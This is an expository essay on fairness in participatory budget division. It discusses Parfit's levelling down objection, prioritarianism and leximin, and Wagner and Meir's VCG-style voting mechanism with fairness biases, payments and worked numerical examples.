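In moral philosophy, cases of this kind are the basis of a well-known argument against equality. In *Equality or Priority?*, Parfit (1995) uses the term *Telic Egalitarians* for people who believe it is in itself bad if some people are worse off than others. If they are right, the disappearance of inequality must be in one way a change for the better, even when the better-off suffer some misfortune and nobody gains. It would then be in one way better if the sighted lost their eyes, even though this did nothing for the blind. Many people find that absurd, an objection Parfit calls the *Levelling Down Objection*.

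The objection is that blinding people for the sake of equality would not be better in any respect. Most egalitarians can oppose it, because they also value other things, such as people being well off, and can say that the harm outweighs the gain in equality. But this reply still assumes that there is a gain. In the budget example, a Telic Egalitarian has to regard the move from 16/17 to one half as an improvement in one respect, although both Ann and Ben lose by it.

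On its own, the smallest-gap criterion is more vulnerable, because it weighs nothing against equality. It corresponds to what Parfit calls *Pure* Egalitarianism, which gives no reason to prefer everyone being equally well off to everyone being equally badly off. Parfit also separates *Strong* Egalitarians, who think that inequality can make an outcome worse overall even when it is worse for nobody, from *Moderates*, who think that in such cases the benefits always outweigh the inequality. Suppose everyone in one community is at 100, a second has half at 100 and half at 200, and a third has half at 70 and half at 200. Moderates prefer the second community to the first, but they may still reject the third, because there the worse-off lose so that others can gain. Of these two views, only Strong Egalitarianism could support moving Ann and Ben to the equal split.

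Parfit (2012), in *Another Defence of the Priority View*, insists that it matters whether equality has some value even in a case where nobody sane would act on it. A moral theory can reach the right verdicts and still be wrong about which facts make outcomes better, and Moderates still count universal misfortune as in one way good. Parfit doesn't think this objection is decisive, since the egalitarian position isn't absurd, but he says it has "considerable force".

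In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, Temkin accepts the conclusion that critics find absurd. He thinks a world where only some people are blind is in one respect worse than a world where everyone is, because it is unfair, though he wouldn't blind anybody. He thinks the objection gets its force from an unstated premise he calls the *Slogan*, that one situation can't be worse than another in any respect if it is worse for nobody. He says this premise also gives Pareto efficiency much of its appeal. Temkin rejects the Slogan because it conflicts with other beliefs about justice. For example, if the wicked flourish more than saints, that seems bad even when nobody would be better off if the wicked flourished less.

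Parfit replies in the 2012 article that a critic of levelling down doesn't need the Slogan. Someone can believe that deserved punishment is good even when it benefits nobody, and still see nothing good in a disaster that leaves everyone equally badly off. That seems right, but it leaves the critic with an intuition about one kind of case instead of a general principle, and Temkin doesn't share the intuition. Their disagreement matters less for the choice of a budget than it might seem, because Temkin's view gives equality only some weight among other values and so doesn't support a rule that would leave Ann and Ben at 0.71 each.

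Those whom Parfit calls *Deontic* Egalitarians avoid the objection. They object to inequality because it involves someone treating people unjustly, not because it is bad in itself, and they can hold that there is reason to remove it only when doing so benefits the worse-off. This view suits a public budget fairly well, because any inequality in satisfaction there results from the city's decision rather than from nature. But it gives the city no reason to close a gap by making everyone worse off.

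### Priority for the worse-off

On Parfit's alternative, the *Priority View*, benefiting people matters more the worse off they are, and equality is no longer an aim. The priority depends on a person's absolute level. Parfit compares this to altitude: people high on a mountain find it harder to breathe, but they would find it just as hard if nobody were lower down. When the commuter has a satisfaction of 3.5 and the parent has 4.3, the case for helping the commuter rests on the 3.5 and would be equally strong if the parent moved away.

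In a budget model, the view means maximising a sum in which each further unit of satisfaction counts for less than the one before. For Ann and Ben, such a rule would give education from 94.1% of the money (16/17), with overwhelming priority for Ben, to 98.8%, with no priority for him, so no degree of priority would lead to the equal split.

Temkin finds the Priority View plausible but denies that it is a kind of egalitarianism, since it implies that any gain to the very best-off is an improvement if the worse-off lose nothing. He also reports an argument by the philosopher Ingmar Persson that the view is closer to egalitarianism than its supporters suppose. Most supporters think that a benefit to a worse-off person improves the outcome more than an equal benefit to a better-off person. The extra improvement isn't extra benefit to anyone, so they, like egalitarians, think that outcomes can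 be better in ways that aren't better for people. If that is acceptable, it is harder to argue against equality by claiming that outcomes can't be better in such ways.

Temkin and John Broome argue that the two views rank outcomes differently, but Marc Fleurbaey disagrees. Enflo (2022), in *The Equivalence of Egalitarianism and Prioritarianism*, sides with Fleurbaey, arguing that the theories are distinct but need not evaluate outcomes differently. This can be true only if egalitarianism also takes into account how well off people are, because minimising the gap alone ranks the equal split first for Ann and Ben, and the Priority View never does.

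*Against Equality and Priority* (Huemer 2012) argues from three premises that equality has no value in itself and that benefits to the worse-off count for no more than equal benefits to others. The first premise is that an outcome is better if it is better for every individual. The second is that an outcome is better if it has a higher total, a higher average and no more inequality. The third is that "better than" is transitive, so if A is better than B and B is better than C, A is better than C. Someone who gives the worse-off strong priority might reject the second premise. If inequality means the largest gap, then moving three people from 3, 3 and 5 to 2.9, 4.9 and 4.9 raises the total without increasing inequality, but it makes the worst-off person worse off.

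### Equality among efficient allocations

A less drastic reply still minimises the gap, but only among Pareto efficient allocations. For Ann and Ben, these are the splits that give education at least 16/17. The gap is smallest at 16/17, so this approach chooses the same split as the egalitarian rule. Some philosophers build the restriction into the idea of equality. For example, *Inequality, injustice and levelling down* defends a principle that ranks one outcome above another whenever the first is Pareto superior to the second.

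The repaired criterion can be erratic, however, because removing a losing budget can change the winner. Suppose that a city has three possible budgets, which give two residents satisfactions of (5, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 9). The last is better for both residents than (3, 3), so (3, 3) isn't efficient and drops out. Of the remaining two, (5, 2) has the smaller gap, so the city chooses it. If a court then forbids the (4, 9) budget, (3, 3) becomes efficient and wins because it has no gap.

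A rule that never does this satisfies *contraction consistency*, meaning that the best option in a list stays best when other options are removed. In *On the possibility of Paretian egalitarianism*, Tungodden and Vallentyne (2004) examine views that promote equality only where this doesn't conflict with efficiency. Given contraction consistency and other widely accepted assumptions, they prove that some of these views are incoherent and that the rest, like leximin, give absolute priority to the worst-off person affected. An efficient form of equality distinct from this priority is possible only if one of the assumptions is dropped, and they end by asking whether it should be contraction consistency.

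Barrett (2018), in *Is Maximin egalitarian?*, argues that maximising the lowest satisfaction is not simply what equality becomes once it respects efficiency. On any reasonable conception of equality, he says, one outcome is sometimes more equal than another even though its worst-off person has less and efficiency doesn't decide between them. Measured by the largest gap, for example, satisfactions of 3, 5 and 5 are more equal than 4, 4 and 9. Barrett shows that if this is accepted, the existing derivations of the egalitarian rule from equality and efficiency become proofs that their assumptions contradict each other. The rule may still have a good defence, for example from the Priority View. But the agreement between the smallest gap and the highest minimum over conceivable voters is a special feature of the budget model and doesn't make them the same ideal.

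### Leximin

Leximin, which raises the lowest satisfaction first and then the second lowest, never levels down, because a change that helps somebody and hurts nobody always counts as an improvement. Such a change raises at least one entry in the sorted list of satisfactions and lowers none. The plain egalitarian rule lacks this guarantee because it can treat such a change as a tie. *Allocation of Divisible Goods under Lexicographic Preferences* (2012) shows the same weakness in another setting. It calls a division equitable when it maximises the smallest share that anyone gets of their favourite goods, and notes that such a division need not be Pareto efficient.

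*Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division* (2026) includes this refinement in the egalitarian rule, as Aziz and colleagues do, and classifies the rule as efficient. Several allocations may tie under the rule, but each voter's satisfaction is the same in all of them.

Leximin also provides much of what people want from equality. A *Pigou–Dalton transfer* moves some satisfaction from a better-off person to a worse-off one, leaving their total unchanged and narrowing the difference between them. Every such transfer is an improvement under leximin. *Negotiating Socially Optimal Allocations of Resources* (2011) credits this result to Moulin. But some changes that widen gaps are also improvements under leximin. For example, it ranks satisfaction levels of 4, 4 and 9 above 3, 5 and 5.

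Leximin's drawback is its extreme concern for whoever is at the bottom. If one resident has 3 and a thousand others have 9, leximin would let all thousand fall to 4 in order to raise the one to 3.01. The Priority View can rule out that exchange, because it allows enough small losses to outweigh a gain to the worst-off. Applying it requires a figure for how much more the worst-off person's gain should count, and Parfit concedes that the view doesn't supply one.

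## How can a mechanism favour equitable allocations and keep voters honest?

The equitable allocation does not depend on anyone's weights, so a city that simply adopted it would not need a vote. In Wagner and Meir's mechanism, residents instead vote on the budget, and the city picks the outcome with the highest total satisfaction after adding a bonus for outcomes it considers fair. Residents whose votes change the result pay for the effect on everyone else, which is meant to make honesty their best strategy.

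### From votes to an outcome

Each resident reports an ideal split of the budget and an ideal tax $t$, which everyone would pay. With $n$ residents and a starting budget of $B_0$, the city then has $B_t=B_0+nt$ to spend. A negative tax hands part of the starting budget back as cash. Person $i$ values the outcome at

$$v_i(x,t)=\sum_{j=1}^{m}\alpha_{ij}\,\theta_j(x_jB_t)-\alpha_{if}\,f(t).$$

Here $f(t)$ measures how much a tax of $t$ hurts, and the weight $\alpha_{if}$ measures how much person $i$ minds being taxed. The shape of $f$ comes from Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, in which each additional unit of money lost hurts less than the one before.

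The city again infers residents' weights from their votes, now including the weight on money. At a resident's ideal outcome, the displeasure from a slightly higher tax equals the extra benefit from spending that money on any one of the funded goods. This gives one equation per funded good, and since the weights on the goods add up to one, the equations determine all the weights. If a resident allocates nothing to a good, the city may have to ask a further question, such as how much extra tax they would pay for a stated amount of spending on it.

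The shorter workshop version of the paper, *Strategy-proof Participatory Budgeting via a VCG-like Mechanism*, has an example with three voters, here called Carla, Dan and Eva. They start with no budget and divide their taxes between two goods, say education and transport. Benefit is the logarithm of spending, and $f(t)=\sqrt t$. With these functions, a voter's weights on the two goods equal their ideal split, and their weight on money is $2/\sqrt t$, where $t$ is their ideal tax. Carla's ideal tax of 6.25 gives her a weight of 0.8 on money.

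Finding the best outcome takes less work than it might seem. Each person's value is a weighted sum, so the total over all residents is $n$ times the value to one imaginary person with the average weights. The city only has to find that person's ideal outcome. Here the average weights are 0.4 on education, 0.6 on transport and 1.03 on money, which leads to a 40/60 split and a tax of 3.75. (The three ideal taxes average 4.20, so the city isn't averaging the votes themselves.)

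### What each voter pays

Without payments, voters could gain by exaggerating. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves method charges each voter for the loss their vote causes the others, or, as Nisan, in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*, puts it, for the damage they cause. An auction in which the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid works on the same principle, because the winner's presence costs the runner-up the item. For a budget, the charge is

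$$p_i=\sum_{k\neq i}v_k(\text{best outcome for the others})-\sum_{k\neq i}v_k(\text{chosen outcome}).$$

Person $i$'s vote can't affect the first sum. If satisfaction and money were measured in the same unit, person $i$'s own value minus the charge would equal everyone's total satisfaction minus a number they can't affect. If they vote honestly, the city maximises that total, so they can't do better by lying.

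But satisfaction from parks and schools isn't measured in money. Pivato (2011), in *A fair pivotal mechanism for nonpecuniary public goods*, raises two objections to using the ordinary method for such goods. First, a given sum matters less to people the more money they have, so a charge in dollars doesn't translate into satisfaction at a constant rate. Second, rich voters can bid more and so have more influence. The top tenth of Americans earned nearly half of all income in 2007, so if bids followed income, this group could effectively decide the outcome.

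Pivato answers the first objection with a lottery. The voter pays a fixed fee with a probability equal to the charge, so doubling the charge doubles the expected loss of satisfaction, whatever the voter's attitude to money. The city addresses the second objection by setting a separate fee for each wealth group and adjusting the fees after every referendum until all groups have the same average influence.

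Wagner and Meir use the tax vote instead, because it reveals how much each resident minds losing money. They set the payment $P_i$, which comes on top of the tax, so that it hurts person $i$ by exactly $p_i$:

$$P_i=-t+f^{-1}\!\left(f(t)+\frac{p_i}{\alpha_{if}}\right).$$

The workshop version points out that this would be impossible if residents voted only on the split, since the city would then know nothing about their weights on money. For Carla, Dan and Eva the formula gives these payments:

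| Voter | Ideal education / transport | Ideal tax | Weight on money | Loss to the others | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 70% / 30% | 6.25 | 0.8 | 0.123 | 0.62 |
| Dan | 0% / 100% | 2.36 | 1.3 | 0.199 | 0.61 |
| Eva | 50% / 50% | 4.00 | 1.0 | 0.011 | 0.04 |

Eva pays almost nothing because the other two would have chosen nearly the same outcome without her. Dan's participation harms the others much more than Carla's does, but he pays about the same as she does because each unit of money he pays hurts him more than it would hurt her.

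### A loophole in the tax vote

The proof that honesty is optimal has a gap because it assumes the payment formula uses the voter's true weight on money, when the city has only the reported weight. Suppose Carla claims an ideal tax of 4 instead of 6.25, so that the city infers a weight of 1 instead of 0.8. The tax falls from 3.75 to 3.31, and the loss to Dan and Eva falls from 0.123 to 0.104. The city then uses the inferred weight to convert that loss into money, and Carla's payment drops from 0.62 to 0.39. After paying, Carla is about 0.009 more satisfied than under an honest vote. If the city had used the true weight, the lie would have left Carla about 0.011 less satisfied.

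Anyone who owes a payment can gain by slightly overstating how much they mind taxes. Voters still can't gain from lies that leave their reported weight on money unchanged, so the proof covers exaggeration about schools or buses.

The city can close the loophole by dividing each person's value $v_i$ by their weight on money before adding the values up. Everyone's satisfaction is then measured in units of their own dislike of taxes, the payment formula no longer needs $\alpha_{if}$, and the usual argument for honesty works. But in the example, this raises education's share from 40% to 46% and the tax from 3.75 to 4.05, both towards the wishes of Carla, who minds taxes least. If rich people mind taxes less than poor people, Pivato's second objection applies again.

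The bonus for fair outcomes works the same way in both versions. The examples below are about votes on how to split the money and assume that residents report their weights on money honestly.

### A bonus that ignores the votes

To favour some outcomes over others, the city chooses a *bias function* $C(x,t)$, which is higher for outcomes it prefers, and maximises

$$v_{\bar\alpha}(x,t)+C(x,t),$$

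where $\bar\alpha$ stands for the average weights. The favoured outcome could be last year's budget or a particular project as well as an equitable allocation. Voters now also pay for moving the result away from what the city favours. If $\hat g(\bar\alpha)$ is the outcome chosen with everyone's votes and $\hat g(\bar\alpha_{-i})$ the one chosen from the average weights of everyone except $i$, the charge before conversion into money becomes

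$$\hat p_i=\sum_{k\neq i}\Bigl[v_k\bigl(\hat g(\bar\alpha_{-i})\bigr)-v_k\bigl(\hat g(\bar\alpha)\bigr)\Bigr]+n\Bigl[C\bigl(\hat g(\bar\alpha_{-i})\bigr)-C\bigl(\hat g(\bar\alpha)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

If $C$ penalised the gap in satisfaction between the residents who actually vote, they would lose the incentive to be honest, because their votes could change the penalty itself. Suppose Ann cares only about education, while Ben puts a weight of 0.8 on education and 0.2 on transport. They again divide a budget of 1 with square-root benefits, and for simplicity a payment of 1 lowers the payer's satisfaction by 1. The city maximises their total satisfaction minus four times the gap between them.

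If both vote honestly, the city splits the money evenly and each has a satisfaction of 0.71. Without Ben, Ann would have had 1, so he pays the 0.29 she loses and ends up with 0.41. But Ben can copy Ann's vote. Their preferences then look identical, so the measured gap is zero under every split and the city spends everything on education. Ben's true satisfaction is 0.80, and he pays nothing because Ann loses nothing. The lie nearly doubles Ben's result and leaves a real gap of 0.2 that the city can't detect.

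The penalty can instead be 0.8 times the gap between the benefits of the two services, which doesn't depend on votes. Honest votes again produce an even split. If Ben copies Ann, education's share rises to 69%, but after the payment Ben is about 0.03 worse off than if he had voted honestly.

Nisan describes the general form of such mechanisms, known as *affine maximisers*, in which each outcome has a bonus that the designer fixes beforehand. According to a theorem by Roberts, no other mechanism with payments is strategyproof if there are at least three possible outcomes and people may value them in any way. Budget voters have more structured preferences, so the theorem doesn't prove that a vote-dependent bonus must fail here. Nisan notes that in some simpler settings a strategyproof mechanism can even maximise the lowest satisfaction among the participants. However, Wagner and Meir's payment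 method does need a fixed bonus.

This is why they define the equitable allocation over conceivable voters, even though the city may then sacrifice satisfaction to close a gap that does not exist between any two actual residents.

### How strong should the bias be?

Consider a fixed budget of 1 for education and transport, square-root benefits, and average weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Let the bias be $-K$ times the gap between the two benefits. If education gets the share $x$, and this is at least half, the city maximises

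$$0.9\sqrt x+0.1\sqrt{1-x}-K\left(\sqrt x-\sqrt{1-x}\right)=(0.9-K)\sqrt x+(0.1+K)\sqrt{1-x}.$$

The penalty has the same effect as moving $K$ of the average weight from education to transport. With square-root benefits the best shares are proportional to the squares of the weights, so for $K$ up to 0.4

$$x=\frac{(0.9-K)^2}{(0.9-K)^2+(0.1+K)^2}.$$

| $K$ | Education's share | Gap between conceivable voters | Average satisfaction |
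|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.8% | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 94.1% | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| 0.2 | 84.5% | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| 0.3 | 69.2% | 0.28 | 0.80 |
| 0.4 or more | 50.0% | 0 | 0.71 |

$K$ sets how much average satisfaction the city will give up for equality. At $K=0.2$, it accepts a loss of up to 0.2 for each unit by which the gap narrows. The first reductions in the gap require little loss. Raising $K$ from 0 to 0.1 narrows the gap by 0.16 and lowers average satisfaction by less than 0.01. The last step, from 0.3 to 0.4, narrows the gap by 0.28 and lowers average satisfaction by about 0.10.

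Once the penalty is strong enough to produce an even split, small changes in opinion have no effect. The city splits the money evenly whenever the average weight on education lies within $K$ of one half. With $K=0.4$, it does so for every average from 0.1 to 0.9, and with $K=0.5$ or more, the votes don't affect the split.

Suppose a city of 1,000 people has $K=0.4$ and an average weight of 0.8 on education. If a resident whose true weight is 0.9 reports 0.1, the average falls to 0.7992, but the split and the payments don't change. Honesty is still optimal because no lie would make the resident better off, though this one leaves them no worse off.

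Without a bias, an honest vote is strictly better than any lie about the split, as long as the average resident wants some spending on every service. Wagner and Meir value this because Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanisms are vulnerable to groups that coordinate their lies. When honesty is strictly better, each member of such a group would gain by breaking the agreement and voting honestly, so the members can't rely on each other. A strong gap penalty removes this protection, because members may be able to keep to the agreement without being worse off.

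### Imaginary voters

A different bias avoids the ties. The city adds imaginary voters whose ideal split is the equitable allocation and who have no opinion on the tax. If there are $\lambda$ of them for every real resident, the bias is

$$C_\lambda(x,t)=\lambda\Bigl[\hat\Theta^t(xB_t)-\hat\Theta^t(\hat e^tB_t)\Bigr],$$

where $\hat\Theta^t$ is an imaginary voter's satisfaction and $\hat e^t$ is the equitable allocation when the tax is $t$. The bias is zero at the equitable allocation and negative everywhere else. (Wagner and Meir also allow a separate term for the designer's own preferences about the tax.)

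With average weights of 0.9 and 0.1, adding one imaginary voter per resident changes the averages to 0.7 and 0.3, so education gets 84.5%, the same as with $K=0.2$. Adding nine per resident reduces education's share to 58%. No number of imaginary voters makes the split exactly even, because the real votes always affect the averages. For the same reason, two different averages never lead to the same split, and an honest vote is always strictly better than a lie about the services. A city has to choose between this guarantee and being able to reach full equality against the average resident's wishes.

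The imaginary voters can favour one good heavily, even though they are added to promote equality. Suppose spending $X$ on education, parks and transport gives benefits of $\sqrt X$, $2\sqrt X$ and $3\sqrt X$, and the city has 49 million. The equitable allocation is then 36, 9 and 4 million. A voter with that ideal split has weights of about 0.73, 0.18 and 0.08, so the mechanism favours equality in this city by adding voters who care mainly about education. The method also requires an equitable allocation that funds every good, because otherwise the ideal split doesn't determine the imaginary voters' weights.

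### Why the fairness criterion leaves out the tax

A lower tax can narrow the gap between residents who mind the tax a lot and those who hardly mind it, but no split of the budget can. If $f(t)=\sqrt t$ and weights on money range from 0.5 to 2, a tax of 4 lowers one possible voter's satisfaction by 1 unit and another's by 4, a gap of 3. A tax of 1 reduces the gap to 1.5, and only a tax of zero closes it. A penalty on the overall gap would therefore push the tax towards zero even if every resident wanted to pay more for better services, and a city with no other income would end up with no services.

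Wagner and Meir also give a conceptual reason. They want a fair use of public money, whereas the tax comes out of private money.

A bias on the division can still affect the tax indirectly. With square-root benefits, the gap between two services grows with the budget, so a larger budget brings a larger penalty. A gap penalty of $K=0.2$ halves the chosen tax when the average weights are 0.9 and 0.1, there is no starting budget, benefits depend on spending per resident, and $f(t)=t^{3/4}$. This effect doesn't arise with logarithmic benefits, because the gap then depends on the services' shares and not on the size of the budget. A designer who wants to change only the split therefore has to check whether the bias also changes the tax.

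### Payments in a large city

Charging people for their votes would be hard to defend in participatory budgeting, so the size of the payments matters. Wagner and Meir prove that the payments become negligible in large populations if the benefit from a service depends on spending per resident. Without this assumption, the model gives odd results for big cities, because everyone else matches each unit of tax that a resident pays, and ideal taxes can grow without limit as the population grows.

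In a city of $n$ people, one vote moves the average weights by an amount proportional to $1/n$, and normally moves the outcome by a similar amount. Without that vote, the outcome would be the best one for the others, so a small move away from it lowers their satisfaction by only about $1/n^2$ each. The charge is the sum of these losses over $n$ people, so it is proportional to $1/n$.

The first of the two theorems requires that the best outcome for the average weights be unique. Every payment then falls below any chosen amount once the population is large enough. The second theorem adds a technical condition, which ensures that the outcome changes smoothly with the average weights, and limits each payment to a constant divided by $n$. Both theorems assume that the average weights and the starting budget per head stay fixed as the city grows, and that there are limits on how much or how little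 anyone cares about money.

With three voters, Carla pays 0.62. In a city of 3,000, with 1,000 voters like each of Carla, Dan and Eva, each voter like Carla would pay about 0.0004, and all the payments would add up to about 0.81, less than a quarter of one resident's tax. Because the total stays bounded, the city can afford to give each resident a refund at least as large as the most they could have owed, given everyone else's votes. Nobody then pays anything beyond the tax, and residents have the same incentive to vote honestly because their own vote doesn't change their refund.

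In a larger city, residents also gain less by lying in the tax vote, though the best lie is no smaller. If everyone else votes honestly and Carla lies only about the tax, her best claim in any large city is an ideal tax of about 5 instead of 6.25. Her gain shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, and residents may not bother to lie for so little. If many did, the tax would come out too low.

Earlier work had already found vanishing payments where satisfaction is linear in money. Córdoba and Hammond (1998), in *Asymptotically Strategy-Proof Walrasian Exchange*, credit Green and Laffont with proving that, for a finite list of projects, the expected total payment falls to zero as the number of participants grows. Rob and Mitsui later extended the result. Green, Kohlberg and Laffont, in *Partial equilibrium approach to the free rider problem*, give a weaker result in which expected total transfers grow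 as the square root of the population, so the amount per person still becomes small.

With a bias, payments still vanish as $n$ grows if the chosen outcome changes continuously with the average weights near the actual average. The $1/n$ theorem also requires the outcome to change smoothly. In the education and transport example, the outcome under the gap penalty changes continuously, but not smoothly where the even split begins, for instance at an average weight of 0.9 when $K=0.4$. Payments there still shrink at the rate $1/n$ because the outcome never jumps.

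A fixed bonus for exact equality does make the allocation jump. Suppose the city scores each split by average satisfaction and adds 0.1 if the split is exactly even. As the average weight on education passes about 0.775, education's share jumps from 50% to 92%. Near that point, a single vote can move the budget from one split to the other. A resident who cares only about education gains 0.25 in satisfaction from the switch and could be charged nearly that much, even in a city of a million people.

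## What does a worst-case criterion miss about the actual voters?

The bonus for equality can't depend on the votes, so a city that uses it shifts its budget towards an allocation designed for all possible voters. Wagner and Meir accept that this brings an improvement only in the "worst case". The actual voters may be nothing like the worst case, and the city can then end up spending their money in ways that none of them would choose.

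### Services that nobody wants

In the city with 50 million and square-root benefits, an equal split between education, parks and transport gives everyone a satisfaction of 4.08. If an official adds an ice rink that no resident gives any weight, the equitable allocation still gives it a quarter of the budget, or 12.5 million, because someone who cares only about ice rinks is a conceivable voter. The benefit from each of the other services falls to 3.54, and so does every resident's satisfaction.

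The loss is smaller if the city gives equality only some weight. Suppose the average resident cares equally about education, parks and transport, and the mechanism adds one imaginary voter per resident. The rink then gets 5.8% of the budget, about 2.9 million, and everyone ends up at 3.96.

If the city struck out any service that got no votes, one ballot could move 12.5 million, because a single resident asking for a token sum for the rink would return it to the list with its full quarter. The favoured allocation would also depend on the votes again, which the fixed bonus was meant to avoid.

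### Services that few people want

Suppose 1,000 residents each care about only one of two services, education or transport, and both services have the same benefit function. The table shows education's share of the budget as fewer residents care about transport.

| Supporters of education / transport | Equitable allocation | Egalitarian rule, actual residents only | Proportional rule |
|---|---|---|---|
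| 700 / 300 | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| 999 / 1 | 50% | 50% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 / 0 | 50% | 100% | 100% |

The last column follows *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2019), which calls a rule proportional if, whenever every voter wants only one good, each good's share equals the fraction of voters who want it. *Price of Fairness in Budget Division for Egalitarian Social Welfare* (2020) notes that the egalitarian rule treats voters who approve of the same projects as a single voter. The egalitarian result does change when the last supporter of transport moves away, but the equitable allocation stays the same.

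Ignoring how many voters support each project can be reasonable. A door-to-door service for wheelchair users may have very few supporters, and a proportional rule would give it very little. But the equitable allocation protects a preference that no voter holds as much as one held by a single voter.

### How the city lists its services

With two services and equal benefit functions, education gets half the budget. If the city lists primary and secondary schools separately and gives each the same benefit function as before, each of the three items gets a third. The schools' share rises to two thirds, although neither the schools nor the residents' opinions have changed. With nine school items, it would be 90%.

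Voting theorists have conditions meant to prevent this. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) studies rules that give each alternative a share, and one of its conditions is *composition-consistency*. Suppose a rule splits everything equally between $a$ and $b$, and someone adds a clone of $b$, an alternative that compares with $a$ exactly as $b$ does. If the rule would give $b$ 2/3 and the clone 1/3 in a contest between only those two, it must still give $a$ half, with a third going to $b$ and a sixth to the clone. For all-or-nothing projects, *A Framework for Approval-based Budgeting Methods* (2018) considers a school renovation that could also be submitted as separate projects for painting the interior, painting the exterior and buying furniture. One of the paper's conditions requires that if the whole renovation would be funded, at least one of the parts must be funded after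 the split.

The equitable allocation can meet composition-consistency's requirement on the total if the city adjusts the benefit functions. Suppose that primary and secondary schools are equally large. A million spent on primary schools alone then benefits them as much as two million spread over both types, so the benefit of $X$ million to either type should be $\theta(2X)$ instead of $\theta(X)$. Each type then needs only half as much money to reach a given level of benefit, and the schools together again get half the budget.

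The utilitarian rule can need the same correction. With square-root benefits and no adjustment, the schools' share would fall from a half to a third if residents split a weight of 0.5 on education into 0.25 for each kind of school. With logarithmic benefits, the schools' total would stay the same, because the utilitarian rule gives each item a share equal to its average weight. The equitable allocation would still raise the schools' share to two thirds. Votes don't affect that allocation, so it depends entirely on whoever writes the list and judges the size of each item, and a department could gain money by being listed as several items.

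### Services that do the least with the money

In the city with 49 million, the equitable split of 36, 9 and 4 million gives everyone a satisfaction of 6. If every resident cared equally about the three services, the utilitarian rule would reverse the order and spend 3.5, 14 and 31.5 million. The benefits would be 1.9, 7.5 and 16.8, and each resident would have a satisfaction of about 8.7. The equitable split would therefore give these residents nearly a third less satisfaction than they could have had, to protect a hypothetical voter who cares only about education.

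A really poor project does far more damage. Suppose the city adds a fourth service that gives half as much benefit as education for the same money, $\tfrac12\sqrt X$ instead of $\sqrt X$. The common level falls from 6 to 3.0, and the new service takes 36.6 million, three quarters of the budget. If it gave only a quarter as much benefit as education, $\tfrac14\sqrt X$, it would take 45 million. Wagner and Meir assume that benefit always rises with spending, which rules out a project that achieves nothing but still allows one that achieves almost nothing.

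A similar objection applies to putting the worst-off people first. Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, defends the *difference principle*, which judges economic institutions by the prospects of the least advantaged. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, imagines a doctor with one dose of antibiotic and two patients who will die of pneumonia without it. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. Harsanyi argues that the principle requires giving the dose to the cancer patient, who is worse off, although the other patient would benefit much more.

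### If nobody is single-minded

Most of these results come from conceivable voters who care about one service and nothing else. Few residents are like that, so a designer might assume that everyone puts a weight of at least $\varepsilon$ on each of the $m$ services. The most extreme voters left are those who give every service $\varepsilon$ and add the remaining $1-m\varepsilon$ to a favourite, good $j$. If $b_k$ is the benefit from good $k$, such a voter's satisfaction is

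$$\varepsilon\sum_{k=1}^{m}b_k+(1-m\varepsilon)\,b_j.$$

The first term is the same whichever service is the favourite. The largest gap between any two voters is therefore $(1-m\varepsilon)(b_{\max}-b_{\min})$, which is the old gap multiplied by a constant. As long as $\varepsilon$ is below $1/m$, the same allocation minimises both gaps, so the city still spends 36, 9 and 4 million even though the designer has made the voters more alike.

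The egalitarian rule's result does change once $\varepsilon$ is large enough. A voter with weights of 36/49, 9/49 and 4/49 on education, parks and transport has the 36, 9 and 4 split as their ideal, and every other split gives this voter less than 6. As long as such a voter is possible, no allocation can give everyone more than 6. When $\varepsilon$ exceeds 4/49 (about 0.082), the assumption excludes this voter and the city can do better than 6.

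| Minimum weight $\varepsilon$ | Egalitarian split (millions) | Lowest satisfaction | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4/49 | 36, 9, 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 34.4, 8.6, 6.0 | 6.01 | 1.03 |
| 0.2 | 20.0, 8.9, 20.0 | 6.57 | 3.58 |
| 1/3 | 3.5, 14, 31.5 | 8.73 | 0 |

At $\varepsilon=0.2$, the egalitarian split gives every voter who is still conceivable at least 6.57, while the equitable allocation gives each of them 6. Equality now makes all the voters it was designed for worse off, as it did Ann and Ben. At $\varepsilon=1/3$, all voters have identical weights, so every allocation has a gap of zero and the criterion can't distinguish between them.

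So under the more realistic assumption about voters, the smallest-gap allocation is no better, and it no longer agrees with the egalitarian rule, which was the best argument for it.

### A guarantee that uses the votes

In work on budgets, "worst case" often refers instead to a guarantee that holds for every possible set of votes, under a rule that adapts the allocation to those votes. In the city with 49 million, such a rule can guarantee everyone at least 6, because it can always choose the fixed allocation of 36, 9 and 4. It can't guarantee more, since a voter with weights of 36/49, 9/49 and 4/49 may be among the voters. The two approaches therefore have the same guaranteed minimum. But if all the residents care equally about the three services, the adaptive rule can give them 8.7, while the fixed allocation still gives them 6.

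Cardi, Gourvès and Lesca (2021), in *Worst-case Bounds for Spending a Common Budget*, prove a guarantee that depends on the size of people's requests. In their model, $n$ people submit demands that a planner must accept or reject whole, and each person's satisfaction is the money spent on their own accepted demands. Suppose Alice asks for 29, 25 and 20 out of a budget of 100, and Bob asks for 19, 17 and 16. No selection gives them 50 each. The planner can give the worse-off person at most 45, by accepting Alice's two smaller demands and all of Bob's.

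Smaller demands are easier to fit in. Cardi and colleagues show that if $n$ people share a budget and no demand exceeds $1/(nk)$ of it, for a whole number $k$, everyone can get at least $k/(k+1)$ of an equal share. (They assume that each person asks for more than an equal share in total, since the planner could otherwise accept everything that person wants.) The planner reserves an equal share for each person and accepts that person's demands from the largest down, until the next one doesn't fit. At least $k$ demands fit. The first one that doesn't is larger than the unused part of the share but no larger than any accepted demand, so the unused part is at most $1/(k+1)$ of the share. If three people share 120 and no demand exceeds 10, then $k$ is 4 and each person gets at least 32 out of 40.

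These demands are private, whereas everyone shares the services in a city budget. *Satisfactory Budget Division* (Gourvès, Lampis and colleagues, 2025) gives a guarantee for shared projects and a divisible budget. Each person states how much every project needs, with the total within the budget, and is satisfied if at least half of the projects get that much. Whatever the requests are, the city can satisfy at least $(n+1)/2$ of the $n$ people by adopting one person's requests as the budget.

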